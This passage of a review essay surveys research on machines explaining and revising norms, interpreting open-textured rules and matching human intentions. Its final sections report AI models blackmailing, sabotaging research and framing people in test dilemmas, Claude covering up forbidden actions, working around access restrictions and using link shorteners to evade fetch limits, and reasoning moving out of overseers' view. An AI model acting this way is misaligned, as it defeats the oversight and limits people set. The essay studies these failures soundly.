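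A person can ask the robot what its rules are, what it did and which rules it broke. "Why" questions take more work. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, a companion paper by Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), explains how the robot answers them. It first checks that the question describes what happened. If someone asks why it didn't buy anything, for example, it corrects them by replying that it bought the glasses. If the description is accurate, the robot looks for another plan that would have made it false. If it finds none, it answers that nothing else was possible. Otherwise, it compares the rules that plan would have broken with the ones it actually broke.

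Suppose the person asks why the robot bought the glasses. The robot did buy them, so the question's premise is true. The robot finds another plan, which is to pick up the watch, pay for it and leave. That plan breaks the second rule once, for the glasses, just as the actual plan broke it once, for the watch. The robot therefore replies that it could have avoided buying the glasses without breaking a more important rule. If the person asks how, the robot describes buying the watch.

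Someone who needed the watch that evening and could have waited a month for the glasses would now see an error of intent. The robot treated the two as interchangeable because nobody had told it otherwise. Reading out its rules might not have revealed this, since "leave the store while holding everything" sounds like what the person wanted. In the example, the conversation takes place after the robot has spent the money, but the planner plans from the rules and a model of the store, so there seems to be no technical reason why the person could not ask beforehand.

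The robot's answer depends on the exact wording of the question. When asked why it didn't buy everything, it answers that this was impossible. When asked why it didn't leave the store holding everything, it answers that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. When questioned further, it describes how it could have walked out with glasses it hadn't paid for.

### Changing a rule in plain language

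In the same system, a person adds a rule by telling the robot that it "must" or "mustn't" do something, and removes one with phrases such as "you don't have to" or "you may". She can also test a change before making it. If she asks the robot to suppose it did not have to leave with everything, it reports that it would simply have left the store, breaking no rules. She then knows, before changing the rule, that the robot had no other reason to buy anything. If she wants to keep a hypothetical change, she says "make it so".

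This is much closer to what the flood coordinator needs. She could ask the truck where it would go if it were allowed to stop in the ambulance bay, then confirm the change or drop it.

But Kasenberg and colleagues assume that every new rule outranks all the older ones, and this can go badly wrong. In one of their examples, a person tells the robot that it must not leave the store, and the robot agrees. If it planned another trip under that rule, it would have to stay in the store. If an impatient owner repeated the order to leave with everything and the robot stored it as a new rule, the order would outrank the ban on stealing, and the best plan in the table would be to buy one object and steal the other. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that a later version, which they had not built, could show the person what it would do with the new rule at different priorities and ask which she prefers.

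The system also understands only a narrow range of language, limited to rules with a single "always" or "eventually" and no alternatives joined by "or". To remove a rule, the person has to state it exactly, and if she gets it slightly wrong, the robot doesn't ask which rule she means. A current language model would handle loose wording far better, but it could also misread a rule that the older program would have rejected.

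Kasenberg and colleagues showed 89 people transcripts of conversations with the shopping robot. One group read the system's own answers. Another read vague answers that the researchers had written, such as saying that the alternative would have broken more important rules. A third read answers with the same content as the system's, but with the logic translated word by word into English. People who read the system's answers agreed more strongly that they understood the robot and how it made decisions. They also trusted its ability to follow norms more than the group that read the literal translations did. The difference in trust between them and the group that read the vague answers fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060), although Kasenberg and colleagues count their prediction about trust as confirmed.

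These are ratings of how well people felt they understood. Participants did not have to predict what the robot would do next or find an error. The experiment also tested only the explanations, not rule changes, so it did not measure whether such conversations reduce mistakes.

### When several parties have a say

The coordinator shares an interest in the ambulance bay with the hospital, the town and the truck's manufacturer, which may all have rules about it. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, proposed a component that settles conflicts between such rules by formal argumentation, a branch of logic for working out which arguments survive when some of them attack others. Each interested party has a stand-in inside the machine that argues from that party's norms. The design is named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience.

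Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The norms and the sensor data produce five arguments:

- **A (parents):** smoking is bad behaviour, so the house should tell the parents, and once it has told them it should not call the police.
- **B (law):** smoking is illegal, so the house should call the police.
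- **C (manufacturer):** the company should do right by its customers, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it.
- **D (teenager):** if the smoking is medicinal, it does not follow that it is illegal.
- **E (observation):** the smoking is recreational.

A and C each conflict with B. D attacks B by challenging the inference from smoking to illegality, and E attacks D. An argument survives if every argument that attacks it is itself attacked by one that survives. Nothing attacks E, so it survives and D does not. That leaves two consistent outcomes. Either B and E survive and the house calls the police, or A, C and E survive and it tells only the parents.

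To choose between them, the program compares the values behind the arguments. In the example, legality ranks first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good service to customers and health. Liao and colleagues consider two methods of comparison. Under one, an outcome wins if it includes a value ranked at least as high as every value on the other side. B rests partly on legality, so the house calls the police. (Under the other method, the two outcomes tie.) Moving privacy above legality would reverse the decision, because C rests partly on privacy. The arguments make the decision easy to explain, but here it depends on the ranking, which comes from outside the debate. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply the ranking, or the user if the system cannot do much harm.

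Facts can settle the matter without any ranking. If the smoking were medicinal, E would disappear, D would defeat B, and only the parents would hear about it.

The later version, *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), drops the fixed ranking because the parties may never agree on one. The advisor first checks whether the parties' arguments already settle the matter. If they don't, it pools their norms, which can produce arguments that none of the parties had alone. For instance, a company's norms may count being registered in Norway as doing business there, while the legal norms require any firm doing business there to comply with European data-protection law. Together, these norms produce an argument that the company's smart speaker must comply. The advisor applies its own rules about which party has precedence in the situation only if pooling fails.

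The parties do not talk to each other or to the machine in this process. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that they have to write their norms beforehand because a machine may have to decide on the spot and cannot wait for their views. A mother who objects to the house calling the police can get an explanation from it, but to change its behaviour she would have to amend her family's norms offline. Other parties can inspect those norms, which gives some protection against a bad one. A party that drafts its norms after seeing everyone else's has an advantage, which may be unfair. The support for the advisor consists of worked examples and proofs about the logic, so a reduction in errors is expected but has not been shown.

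### Drawing the rules out of people

All these systems need somebody to supply the rules, and people are not good at listing their own. Liao and colleagues describe a simple method in which each party marks, in a table of situations, what the machine should do in each. The method is easy to understand, but the table soon becomes unmanageable as features are added. With ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a child is involved, there are 1,024 possible situations, and nobody will fill in that many rows thoughtfully. General rules with exceptions are far more compact, but people have to think of the exceptions.

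Conversation could help, because people often notice a rule only when something breaks it. The coordinator may not think about ambulance bays until the truck proposes to park in one. In *MoralDial*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained chatbots on roughly similar exchanges. A user asks a moral question and the chatbot answers. If the answer conflicts with the user's values, the user states the rule it broke, and the chatbot gives a new answer that follows it. Other exchanges train the chatbot to explain its answers and to apply a rule from earlier in the conversation to a new question. Of about 384,000 training examples, 43,000 teach the chatbot to revise its answer.

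Sun and colleagues call their results promising, but the way they score revision is a problem. A chatbot gets zero if it disagrees with the user's rule both before and after hearing it. This makes sense when the rule is good, but a chatbot that kept a sound answer despite a bad rule would also get zero. (A separate safety score compares answers with rules that nearly everyone accepts.) The scores also come from a program that judges whether an answer agrees with a rule, and it was right 78% of the time. The chatbots are very old by now, but the difficulty remains, because any system that learns rules by deferring to users needs some way to recognise when it shouldn't defer.

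### Explicit rules for a software team

Coding agents are where people most often run into this today, and they already break rules that developers have stated clearly, as the sessions studied by Tang and colleagues showed. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose to store such rules separately from the conversation, as obligations, prohibitions, permissions and commitments. An obligation might require a testing agent to check finished code for privacy leaks. A commitment has the form

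C(x, y, r, u)

which means that x promises y to bring about u if r happens.

Each agent would check its conduct against these rules at three points. It would reject a goal that required breaking one, such as storing data it should not keep. It would then discard unacceptable plans, such as writing a secret access key into the code. Finally, it would monitor its actions, so that it could delete users' addresses if a badly configured tool began logging them. When somebody breaks a commitment, the system would automatically create a new one, perhaps to reassign the job or pass it to a human reviewer.

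This approach seems well suited to a rule such as "mark a task as done only after a developer has approved it." A separate check could compare each task marked "done" with the record of approvals and block any without one. The approach would help less when the machine misreads what people intend, because a language model has to turn what they say into formal rules and can get those rules wrong.

In one of Dam and colleagues' examples, a team leader tells the coding agent, "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours." (A pull request asks the team to accept a change to the code.) The system records a commitment to review the request within 24 hours, provided someone submits it. If the agent has already submitted it, this is a fair record of her promise. But if the agent takes 20 hours to submit it, the leader may think she promised to finish within the remaining four, while the formal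 version could be read as giving her another 24. Reading the commitment back to her in ordinary words, with a date and time, would probably reveal the mismatch.

Dam and colleagues want rules to change as laws and projects change, with people involved, but they don't specify which people. They have built the core of the individual agents, but in December 2025 they were still planning the reasoning about norms across a team, the experiments on it and the studies with working developers.

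### Rules for the conversation itself

A machine that discusses rules also needs rules for how to talk. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that no single standard suits every conversation, because conversations have different purposes. The paper starts from Grice's maxims, under which speakers should be relevant and clear, give enough information but not too much, and avoid saying things they believe are false or lack evidence for. These maxims apply almost everywhere, but what satisfies them depends on the setting.

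In science, speakers should have evidence and should not present opinion as fact. Even there, standards are stricter for a journal article than for a chat between colleagues, who may usefully share hunches. Civility and sincerity matter more in democratic debate, because people who disagree still have to live together and because much of what they say concerns their needs and identities and cannot be checked like a measurement. In storytelling, originality matters and factual truth hardly does, so a chatbot that invents a chemical compound may please a novelist, even though the same answer would fail a chemist.

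Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the same reasoning to what kinds of statement a machine should make. They are wary of machines that express feelings, since "I'm so angry" seems to presuppose a mind. They allow exceptions for role-play, and for a therapy program if it helps the patient and nobody is misled about what the program is. They also doubt that a machine should make promises it can't remember or keep. That concern applies less now, because many agents keep records and act on them.

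Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a philosophical argument and report no experiment. The argument is convincing on its main point, but it creates a difficulty that they partly acknowledge. Real conversations mix settings (political satire is both creative and political), so somebody has to decide which standard applies. If the machine takes the user's word for it, a user who wants something harmful can call it fiction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would like public discussion to help settle the standards. That could determine what is allowed in fiction, but the machine would still have to work out whether a request is for fiction.

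### Who should be able to change what

The proposals differ most in how much power they give the person who happens to be talking to the machine.

| Proposal | Who may change a rule | How anyone checks the change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Rule authors; two people together can override a ban | Testing before use; operators read changes; lawyers receive a report of each override | Expected |
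| Kasenberg and colleagues | Any user | The user can try it with "suppose" | Not measured; people rated the explanations |
| Jiminy Advisor | Each party, for its own norms, offline | Other parties can inspect it | Expected |
| Sun and colleagues | The user, within a conversation | No check on the user's rule when the chatbot revises | Scores for answers, not for actions |
| Dam and colleagues | People on the project, not specified further | Human oversight, not specified further | Expected; studies planned |

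A stranger could remove the shopping robot's ban on stealing with one correctly worded sentence. Kasenberg and colleagues recognised this, and suggested that only trusted users should be able to remove norms and that some moral norms should perhaps be permanent. The governor's requirement for two people is a stronger protection, at least in principle. If each of them would wrongly approve one bad change in 20, and they judge independently, both will approve only one in 400. But if the second signs whatever the first has signed, both will approve one in 20.

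Another option is to let anybody make a rule stricter but require authority to relax one. The governor works this way, since one operator can stop an attack. This suits weapons because holding fire is usually the safer mistake. Elsewhere, tightening a rule may be no safer than relaxing it. The shopping robot became useless when it was forbidden to leave the store, and a passer-by who forbade the truck to enter the hospital grounds could do serious damage.

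Restricting who may change the rules also leaves a gap, because a user can get the same result by changing the facts the machine is given. The teenager in the smart home cannot change the law's norms, but if he claims that the marijuana is medicinal and no sensor can show otherwise, the system accepts argument D and rejects B. The robot on the desk that walked forward because someone promised to catch it had the same weakness. A machine should therefore ask for better evidence when a claim would switch off an important rule than when it would only change a route. The coordinator's claim that the hospital is empty is easy to check, so the truck or its supervisor should confirm it with the hospital before the truck blocks the bay.

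Machines can also influence people. Jackson and Williams found signs that a robot's badly timed question can change what people think is acceptable, and a machine that explains its rules has many more opportunities to do this. The ratings that Kasenberg and colleagues collected are a small example. The robot behaved identically in every transcript, and two of the three versions gave the same reasons, yet people trusted its ability to follow norms more when it gave those reasons in better English. Good English is not evidence of good rules, since a robot with its priorities in the wrong order could explain a theft just as smoothly by saying that leaving the watch behind would have broken a more important rule.

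The robot could partly remedy this by telling people who set the ranking and when. People are more likely to object if it says "The manufacturer ranked legality above privacy" than if it says "calling the police was more important." Instead of asking people whether they trust the robot, researchers could also give some of them a robot with a bad rule and count how many notice the problem after talking to it and how many are persuaded that the rule is right.

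## Whether machines can match human intentions and ethical rules

A machine can explain its rules well even when they are wrong, so people need a standard to judge the rules against. A machine might match the wording of an order, the intent behind it, a rule as written, or that rule as the people who live under it would apply it. A claim that machines can do what humans want may be true for one of these standards and false for another.

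In *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, Licato (2021) imagines a homeowners' association that buys a guard robot for its small park and gives it one rule, "No vehicles in the park." To extend his example, suppose the association's president is sitting in the park when two petrol motorcycles roar past. She wants quiet, so she tells the robot, "Clear the bikes out of the park." Suppose also that the residents dislike noise and don't want fast machines near small children.

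| In the park | Her words | Her intent | Rule as written | Rule as residents would apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol motorcycle | Remove | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Silent electric motorcycle | Remove | Leave | Remove | Remove |
| Child's bicycle | Remove | Leave | Unclear | Leave |
| Ambulance on a call | Leave | Leave | Remove | Leave |

No two of the last four columns are the same, so the robot cannot match all four targets at once.

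*Beyond Instruction Following* (2024) separates instructions, which an agent can follow without knowing the background, from rules, which are abstract and require judgement about when they apply. The distinction is less clear than this, because the president's order is a specific instruction and the robot still needs the background to leave the child's bicycle alone.

Her intent may also be incomplete. The philosophical paper *Inquiry in Action* argues that people can act on intentions whose content is not yet clear, and discover some of it as they go. If the president has never thought about electric motorcycles, the robot has no intent to match until she makes up her mind, and its question may prompt her to do so.

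A machine also can't infer the last column just from what is good for the residents. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that communities also keep "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. In their analysis, such rules make a system of norms more robust and help it adapt when people's confidence in its stability is shaken. A robot that enforced only the rules it judged useful would therefore depart from what the community does.

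### Rules with open texture

The ban on vehicles comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it to show that rules have open texture. The book that Lawless and colleagues edited includes a chapter by Quandt and Licato on machines and such rules, *Problems of Autonomous Agents following Informal, Open-textured Rules*. Licato returned to the subject a year later with the guard robot. The argument against matching runs as follows:

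1. Everyday rules contain words, such as "vehicle" or "reasonable", that leave some cases open.
2. Defining those words more exactly takes further words, which leave cases open too.
3. The text of a rule therefore never settles every case.
4. A machine has only the text, perhaps with a set of labelled examples.
5. So it cannot reliably apply the rule as the community would.

In Licato's story, the robot first snatches a child's toy car and throws it out of the park. The association changes the rule to "motorized vehicles" and tells the robot to deal with violations "in an appropriate manner". The robot then does nothing about a deafening motorcycle, because it can't determine what would be appropriate. Next, the manufacturer installs a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled cases from other parks. The robot now recognises a motorcycle model it has never seen, but it also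 blocks an ambulance. When a group arrives on mini-mopeds, it expels half of them and ignores the rest, because it rates some of the mopeds 50.01% likely to be vehicles and the others 49.99%.

*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that better drafting can't solve the problem of interpreting rules, because no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. People use values outside the rule to apply it. *Metis AI* (2026) also follows Wittgenstein, and holds that a community's continuing practice determines what a rule means in a new case.

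The first three premises are hard to deny, but they also apply to people, who still manage to apply park rules. The best reply is therefore to dispute the fourth. According to *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), Hart thought that most words have a settled core, where an official should simply apply them (no cars in the park), and that precedent fills in much of the rest. Once the association has ruled that ambulances may enter, everybody can predict how it will rule on fire engines. A machine can read past decisions too, so it doesn't have to rely on the rule's text alone.

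Licato proposes having the robot argue about what the rule means. Suppose the association replaces the ban with a noise limit of 75 decibels and allows reasonable exceptions "for ethical or emergency reasons". A group called Scooters for Charity arrives for its annual picnic on scooters that reach 75.1 decibels. In the group's favour, people ordinarily count charity as an ethical reason, and police don't usually stop a driver for doing 75.1 in a 75 mph zone. Against it, 75.1 is over the limit, and the association may have meant exceptions for urgent cases only. Licato wants the robot to adopt the reading whose supporting arguments are hardest to defeat.

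In 2021 he thought that AI could not yet produce such lists of arguments consistently. Current language models write them easily, and the difficulty now is weighing the arguments as the residents would. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that computers could formally check part of this work, such as whether an argument that balances several rights discusses every right affected. Such a check would show if the robot had left out the neighbours, but not if it had given them too little weight.

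### Consequences and other minds

A rule with almost no open texture can still be hard to keep. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, gives a robot the single rule that it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot knows who owns the cans of each colour, so its moral reasoning could be a trivial program that never makes a mistake. Briggs argues that it would break the rule anyway:

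1. The robot can keep the rule only if it knows which actions would knock down a forbidden tower.
2. The consequences of an action depend on the surroundings in endless ways, so no list of them is complete, and working through them all would take too long.
3. The robot gets some of the facts from people, who may be lying or mistaken, so it also has to infer what they believe and intend.
4. Without both abilities, it will sometimes do wrong, however good its moral reasoning.

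The second premise is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without examining all of them. In Briggs's case, the operator does not own the red tower of cans, and the robot rightly refuses to knock it down. The operator then steers the robot in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it knocks the cans over. A programmer can add a rule about going straight, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or stand next to one that would topple into it. A robot that tried to foresee every trick would soon be overwhelmed, since even four movements (forwards, backwards, left and right) can be combined into 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, sequences of ten.

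The operator then tries to trick the robot by saying that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. A robot that believes everything it is told knocks the tower down. An improved robot trusts its own sensors over the operator, but it obeys when he falsely claims that the owner has given him the tower. A third version stops believing anyone who has ordered something unethical. This defeats the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to people who have forgotten which tower is whose, because it rejects their explanations.

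Briggs proposes that the robot find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the command would destroy the tower, and still wants to go ahead. In his sample conversation, the robot objects that going straight would knock over the red tower, and the operator apologises. This kind of exchange is enough when the operator has made an honest mistake. If the operator were dishonest, the robot would have to judge his trustworthiness from his own statements, and Briggs doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

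This is a good argument against any guarantee that a machine will keep its rules, but a weaker one against the claim that machines can match people. Human guards can't foresee every consequence either, and if a guard let someone demolish the tower because of a convincing forged letter, most people would blame the forger. Before each step, the robot mainly needs to predict what going straight will do now, not search a million sequences, although some harms build up over several steps that look innocent. Briggs himself concludes that nothing in principle prevents a solution.

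Some of the difficulty was specific to an older kind of AI. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that prescriptions of good behaviour are enough for people, but machines need algorithms that specify every scenario in which an ethical decision can arise. They also discussed a machine that is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. Language models learn from text and have no list of scenarios, yet they can easily tell that baking the cake is the ethical choice. Lies remain a problem, because even a robot with excellent common sense can't tell by looking at a tower whether the tower's owner has given it away.

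### What a machine has at stake

Other critics doubt that a machine can understand people at all, however much it knows. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people using a photocopier with a built-in help program. The program could detect only actions that changed the state of the machine, such as pressing a button. It missed the conversation and puzzled looks that would have shown a human helper that the users were lost. Suchman argued that people make sense of each other's actions through the situation they are in, and that the machine had access to very little of that situation. Cameras, microphones and language models have since given machines access to far more of it.

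Greenberg and Marble make a more far-reaching argument in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023). They start from the premise that people recognise each other as persons, which machines cannot do, at least not yet. They add that anyone who relies on a teammate is vulnerable to that teammate's failures, and that people understand this because they can be hurt themselves. A machine has nothing to lose and doesn't mind punishment. They conclude that people have no basis for confidence that a machine will understand their interests and act on them, so judgement should stay with those who can be hurt. One of their examples is a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger at the Moscow Open.

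However, one can know about a harm without being able to suffer it, as vets know what hurts a parrot's wing. A chess robot could likewise learn that fingers break, and stop when one is in the way, without having fingers or fearing for them. Greenberg has worked on something similar, a structured catalogue that traces possible physical harms to people through their bodily vulnerabilities. Greenberg and Marble also distinguish full moral agency, which machines may never have, from a more limited "ethical agency" that they think machines could achieve. Ethical agency would require perception, knowledge and some grasp of other people's minds.

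These premises therefore support a conclusion about responsibility better than one about whether machines can match human intentions and ethical rules. A machine with nothing to lose can't answer for a mistake as a person can, even if it makes fewer mistakes. The claim that people have "no basis for confidence" seems too strong, since a machine's record provides some basis, at least in situations similar to those recorded.

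Part of the gap may also come from people. Greenberg and Marble describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants sent as many messages about the task to an autonomous agent as to a human partner, but sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to humans. Without acknowledgements, a machine has less evidence of whether its partner has understood it.

### Whether the right behaviour is enough

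On one view, a machine only has to match the right behaviour. If the flood coordinator's truck always did what a good colleague would have done, its lack of feelings would not affect whether the pump arrived. Licato tests this view with an imaginary "oracle", a black box that gives the same interpretations of rules as the best possible arguing machine, but without the arguments.

He would still prefer the arguing machine. He doubts that the oracle could give the best answers without weighing arguments internally, and if it does weigh them, it might as well reveal them. The people affected also need reasons before they will accept a decision. He also worries about fairness, because the oracle might let one charity picnic into the park when it was 50.01% confident in an exception, then turn away a similar group the next day at 49.99%.

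The fairness objection depends on a change to the example. If the oracle always gives the same answers as the arguing machine, it treats the second group the same way, and no unfairness arises. The problem is that outsiders couldn't be sure the answers would always match. They can observe only a finite number of decisions, and many different rules would fit all of those but differ on the next. Reasons are useful because they help people predict the next decision, provided they are the reasons that produced the earlier ones.

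### A machine bound by its own reasons

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, also care about reasons, but they reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They belong to the deontological tradition in ethics, which goes back to Immanuel Kant and derives duties from the logic of action. They count behaviour as action only if reasons can explain it as well as physical causes. A mosquito's bite doesn't qualify, and neither does a hiccup, though holding one's breath to stop the hiccups does. Their argument has four steps:

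1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Autonomous actions therefore cannot be unethical.

The third step is the main part of the argument. If reasons justify an action for one agent, they justify it for every agent to whom they apply. An agent must therefore be able to rationally believe that its reasons would still make sense if everyone who had them acted the same way. Lying for convenience fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies. Office workers lied to the Nazi police about where Anne Frank's family was hiding, and their lie passes the test because they wanted to avoid giving the family away and would have done so even if the police hadn't believed them.

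The test applies to machines because nothing in it depends on being human. In one example, a self-driving ambulance uses its siren on non-emergency trips to save time. Its designer has written a separate instruction for each route and time of day. Each instruction would pass the test, because using the siren so rarely would not change how other drivers behave. But the real reason for all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren for that, drivers would ignore sirens. Hooker and Kim therefore require that the test use the true reason, stated in full generality. They regard a neural network's output as a cause of behaviour rather than a reason for it, so the machine would also have to supply reasons.

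This offers less protection than it seems to. A machine that deceives people for convenience isn't a counterexample, because by definition it isn't truly autonomous, but it still deceives people. Hooker and Kim accept that machines which are merely independent of human control are dangerous. They say they are offering a better concept of autonomy, not an engineering solution, and they call building a truly autonomous machine extremely daunting.

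The third premise is also doubtful, because coherence may not be enough to produce all of ethics. A robot that walks past a drowning stranger to save itself trouble would still save itself the trouble if everyone did the same, and it interferes with nobody's plans. Hooker and Kim mention that similar reasoning leads to further principles, one of which might cover this case, but the principles they set out do not obviously cover it.

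Even if the argument succeeds, it addresses a different problem. A coherent truck would not lie about having delivered the pump, but it can't determine from coherence alone which bridge the coordinator meant or whether the park's residents object to electric motorcycles. The test itself is also open-textured, since someone has to decide which description of the ambulance's reason is true.

### Matching people who disagree

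Hooker and Kim discuss a nursing-home robot whose patient refuses her medication and doesn't want the staff to know. They think the robot may tell the staff, because her wish for secrecy is a desire, not a plan of action that the robot would interfere with. If the staff would respond by stopping her from going out, the robot may tell them only if she agreed to such reports when she moved in. Many patients and probably some nurses would reject this reasoning, so there may be no single human view of the case for a robot to match.

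*Metis AI* applies the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term "essentially contested" to concepts such as fairness and justice, whose correct use people permanently and legitimately dispute. Suppose 60% of the park's residents would ban electric motorcycles and 40% would allow them. A robot that bans them agrees with a randomly chosen resident 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen residents agree with each other only

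0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. The robot therefore matches the residents better than they match one another, and it still overrules 40% of them on every occasion. A high rate of agreement with people is a reasonable test where people mostly agree, but it can't show that a machine has treated a minority fairly.

A machine can't avoid the problem by staying neutral. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) notes that when someone asks whether to take a new job, or how to handle a conflict with a friend, any response reflects some values. Anthropic placed the values Claude expressed in 300,000 real conversations on four scales, one of which might run from emotional warmth to rigour, and used the scales to compare models and languages. A difference between languages would be hard to judge from the measurements alone, because the model could be adapting to local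 expectations or treating people inconsistently.

In practice, the developer makes many of these choices. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, and warns that they may not always behave as described. Publishing such a document lets outsiders see the company's aims and object to them, but it doesn't show that their objections are wrong.

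Where people disagree, it probably makes more sense to ask whether a machine follows a procedure they accept. Licato suggests that the US Supreme Court partly discovers the correct reading of a law and partly creates it by deciding. The homeowners' association could do the same. The robot would report that the rule doesn't settle the question of electric motorcycles, the residents would vote, and the robot would apply the result to everyone until they changed it. The 40% would still think the rule is mistaken, but they would have had a vote, and the robot would have a definite answer to match.

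### What training experiments add

Experiments, unlike philosophical arguments, can establish how far a language model extends what it has learned. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested mainly older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could further its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about why the AI was declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. They then tried training on quite different conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This also brought the rate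 to about 1%, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

These results bear most directly on the fourth premise of the argument from open texture. Examples alone were a poor guide to the rule, as Wittgenstein's followers would expect, but reasons helped the model apply it to new cases. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained each of two models on documents that discussed a different statement of how it should behave, then gave both the same training examples. The models could learn different values from those examples, which confirms that examples don't determine a rule and suggests that an explanation can help select one.

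But Kutasov and colleagues tested rules on which nearly everybody agrees, such as the rule against blackmail, so we can learn little from their results about whether a model would handle the mini-mopeds as the residents wished. The reasoning in their training examples was also the explanation that a user would see. Hooker and Kim would require the model to act for the reasons it gives, and the reasoning improved behaviour without proving that the model does so.

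Another finding by Kutasov and colleagues fits badly with the deontological ideal. In a test that gave the AI a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. Hooker and Kim hold that a reason's validity can't depend on who has it. Kutasov and colleagues think that under another name the model fell back on expectations about AI it had learned before its safety training, most likely from science fiction.

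Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. He reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. He also warns that people may catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Both points count against the view that matching behaviour is enough, since people can check only the behaviour they see. They are less relevant to open texture, because a model that covers up a forbidden action has not misread a borderline rule.

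These incidents don't contradict the training results. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training models directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved. Lindsey's incidents show that models still misbehave outside tests, but not how often.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public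 benchmarks, so people had agreed on how to recognise them, whereas anyone building a benchmark for a contested rule would first have to choose a side.

These results don't settle the argument from personhood, although the models improved even though they still had nothing to lose. The results have even less bearing on the frame problem, because the test dilemmas gave the models the relevant facts in writing, while Briggs's robot had to discover them.

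### What conversation could correct

Conversation works best when somebody can answer the robot's question. The robot can ask the president whether she meant the child's bicycle, and it can ask the association about electric motorcycles and use the answer as a precedent. An objection can also correct an honest mistake about consequences, as it does when Briggs's operator apologises. Objecting is much less useful against a liar, because the robot has to check the liar's story with somebody else, such as the tower's owner.

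Recent failures include some of each kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Asking first might have prevented this. In other cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. In the workarounds, missing information was probably not the main problem, since Claude found a way round the limits. It could have asked for access, but only if it was already disposed to raise restrictions with a person instead of treating them as obstacles. That disposition has to come from training, before a conversation begins.

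Asking a machine about its values is also an unreliable way to predict how it will act. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and found that the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model. A coordinator who asks her truck whether it would ever block an ambulance may therefore get an accurate account of what its makers intended, but she would still need to check whether it keeps the ambulance's path clear.
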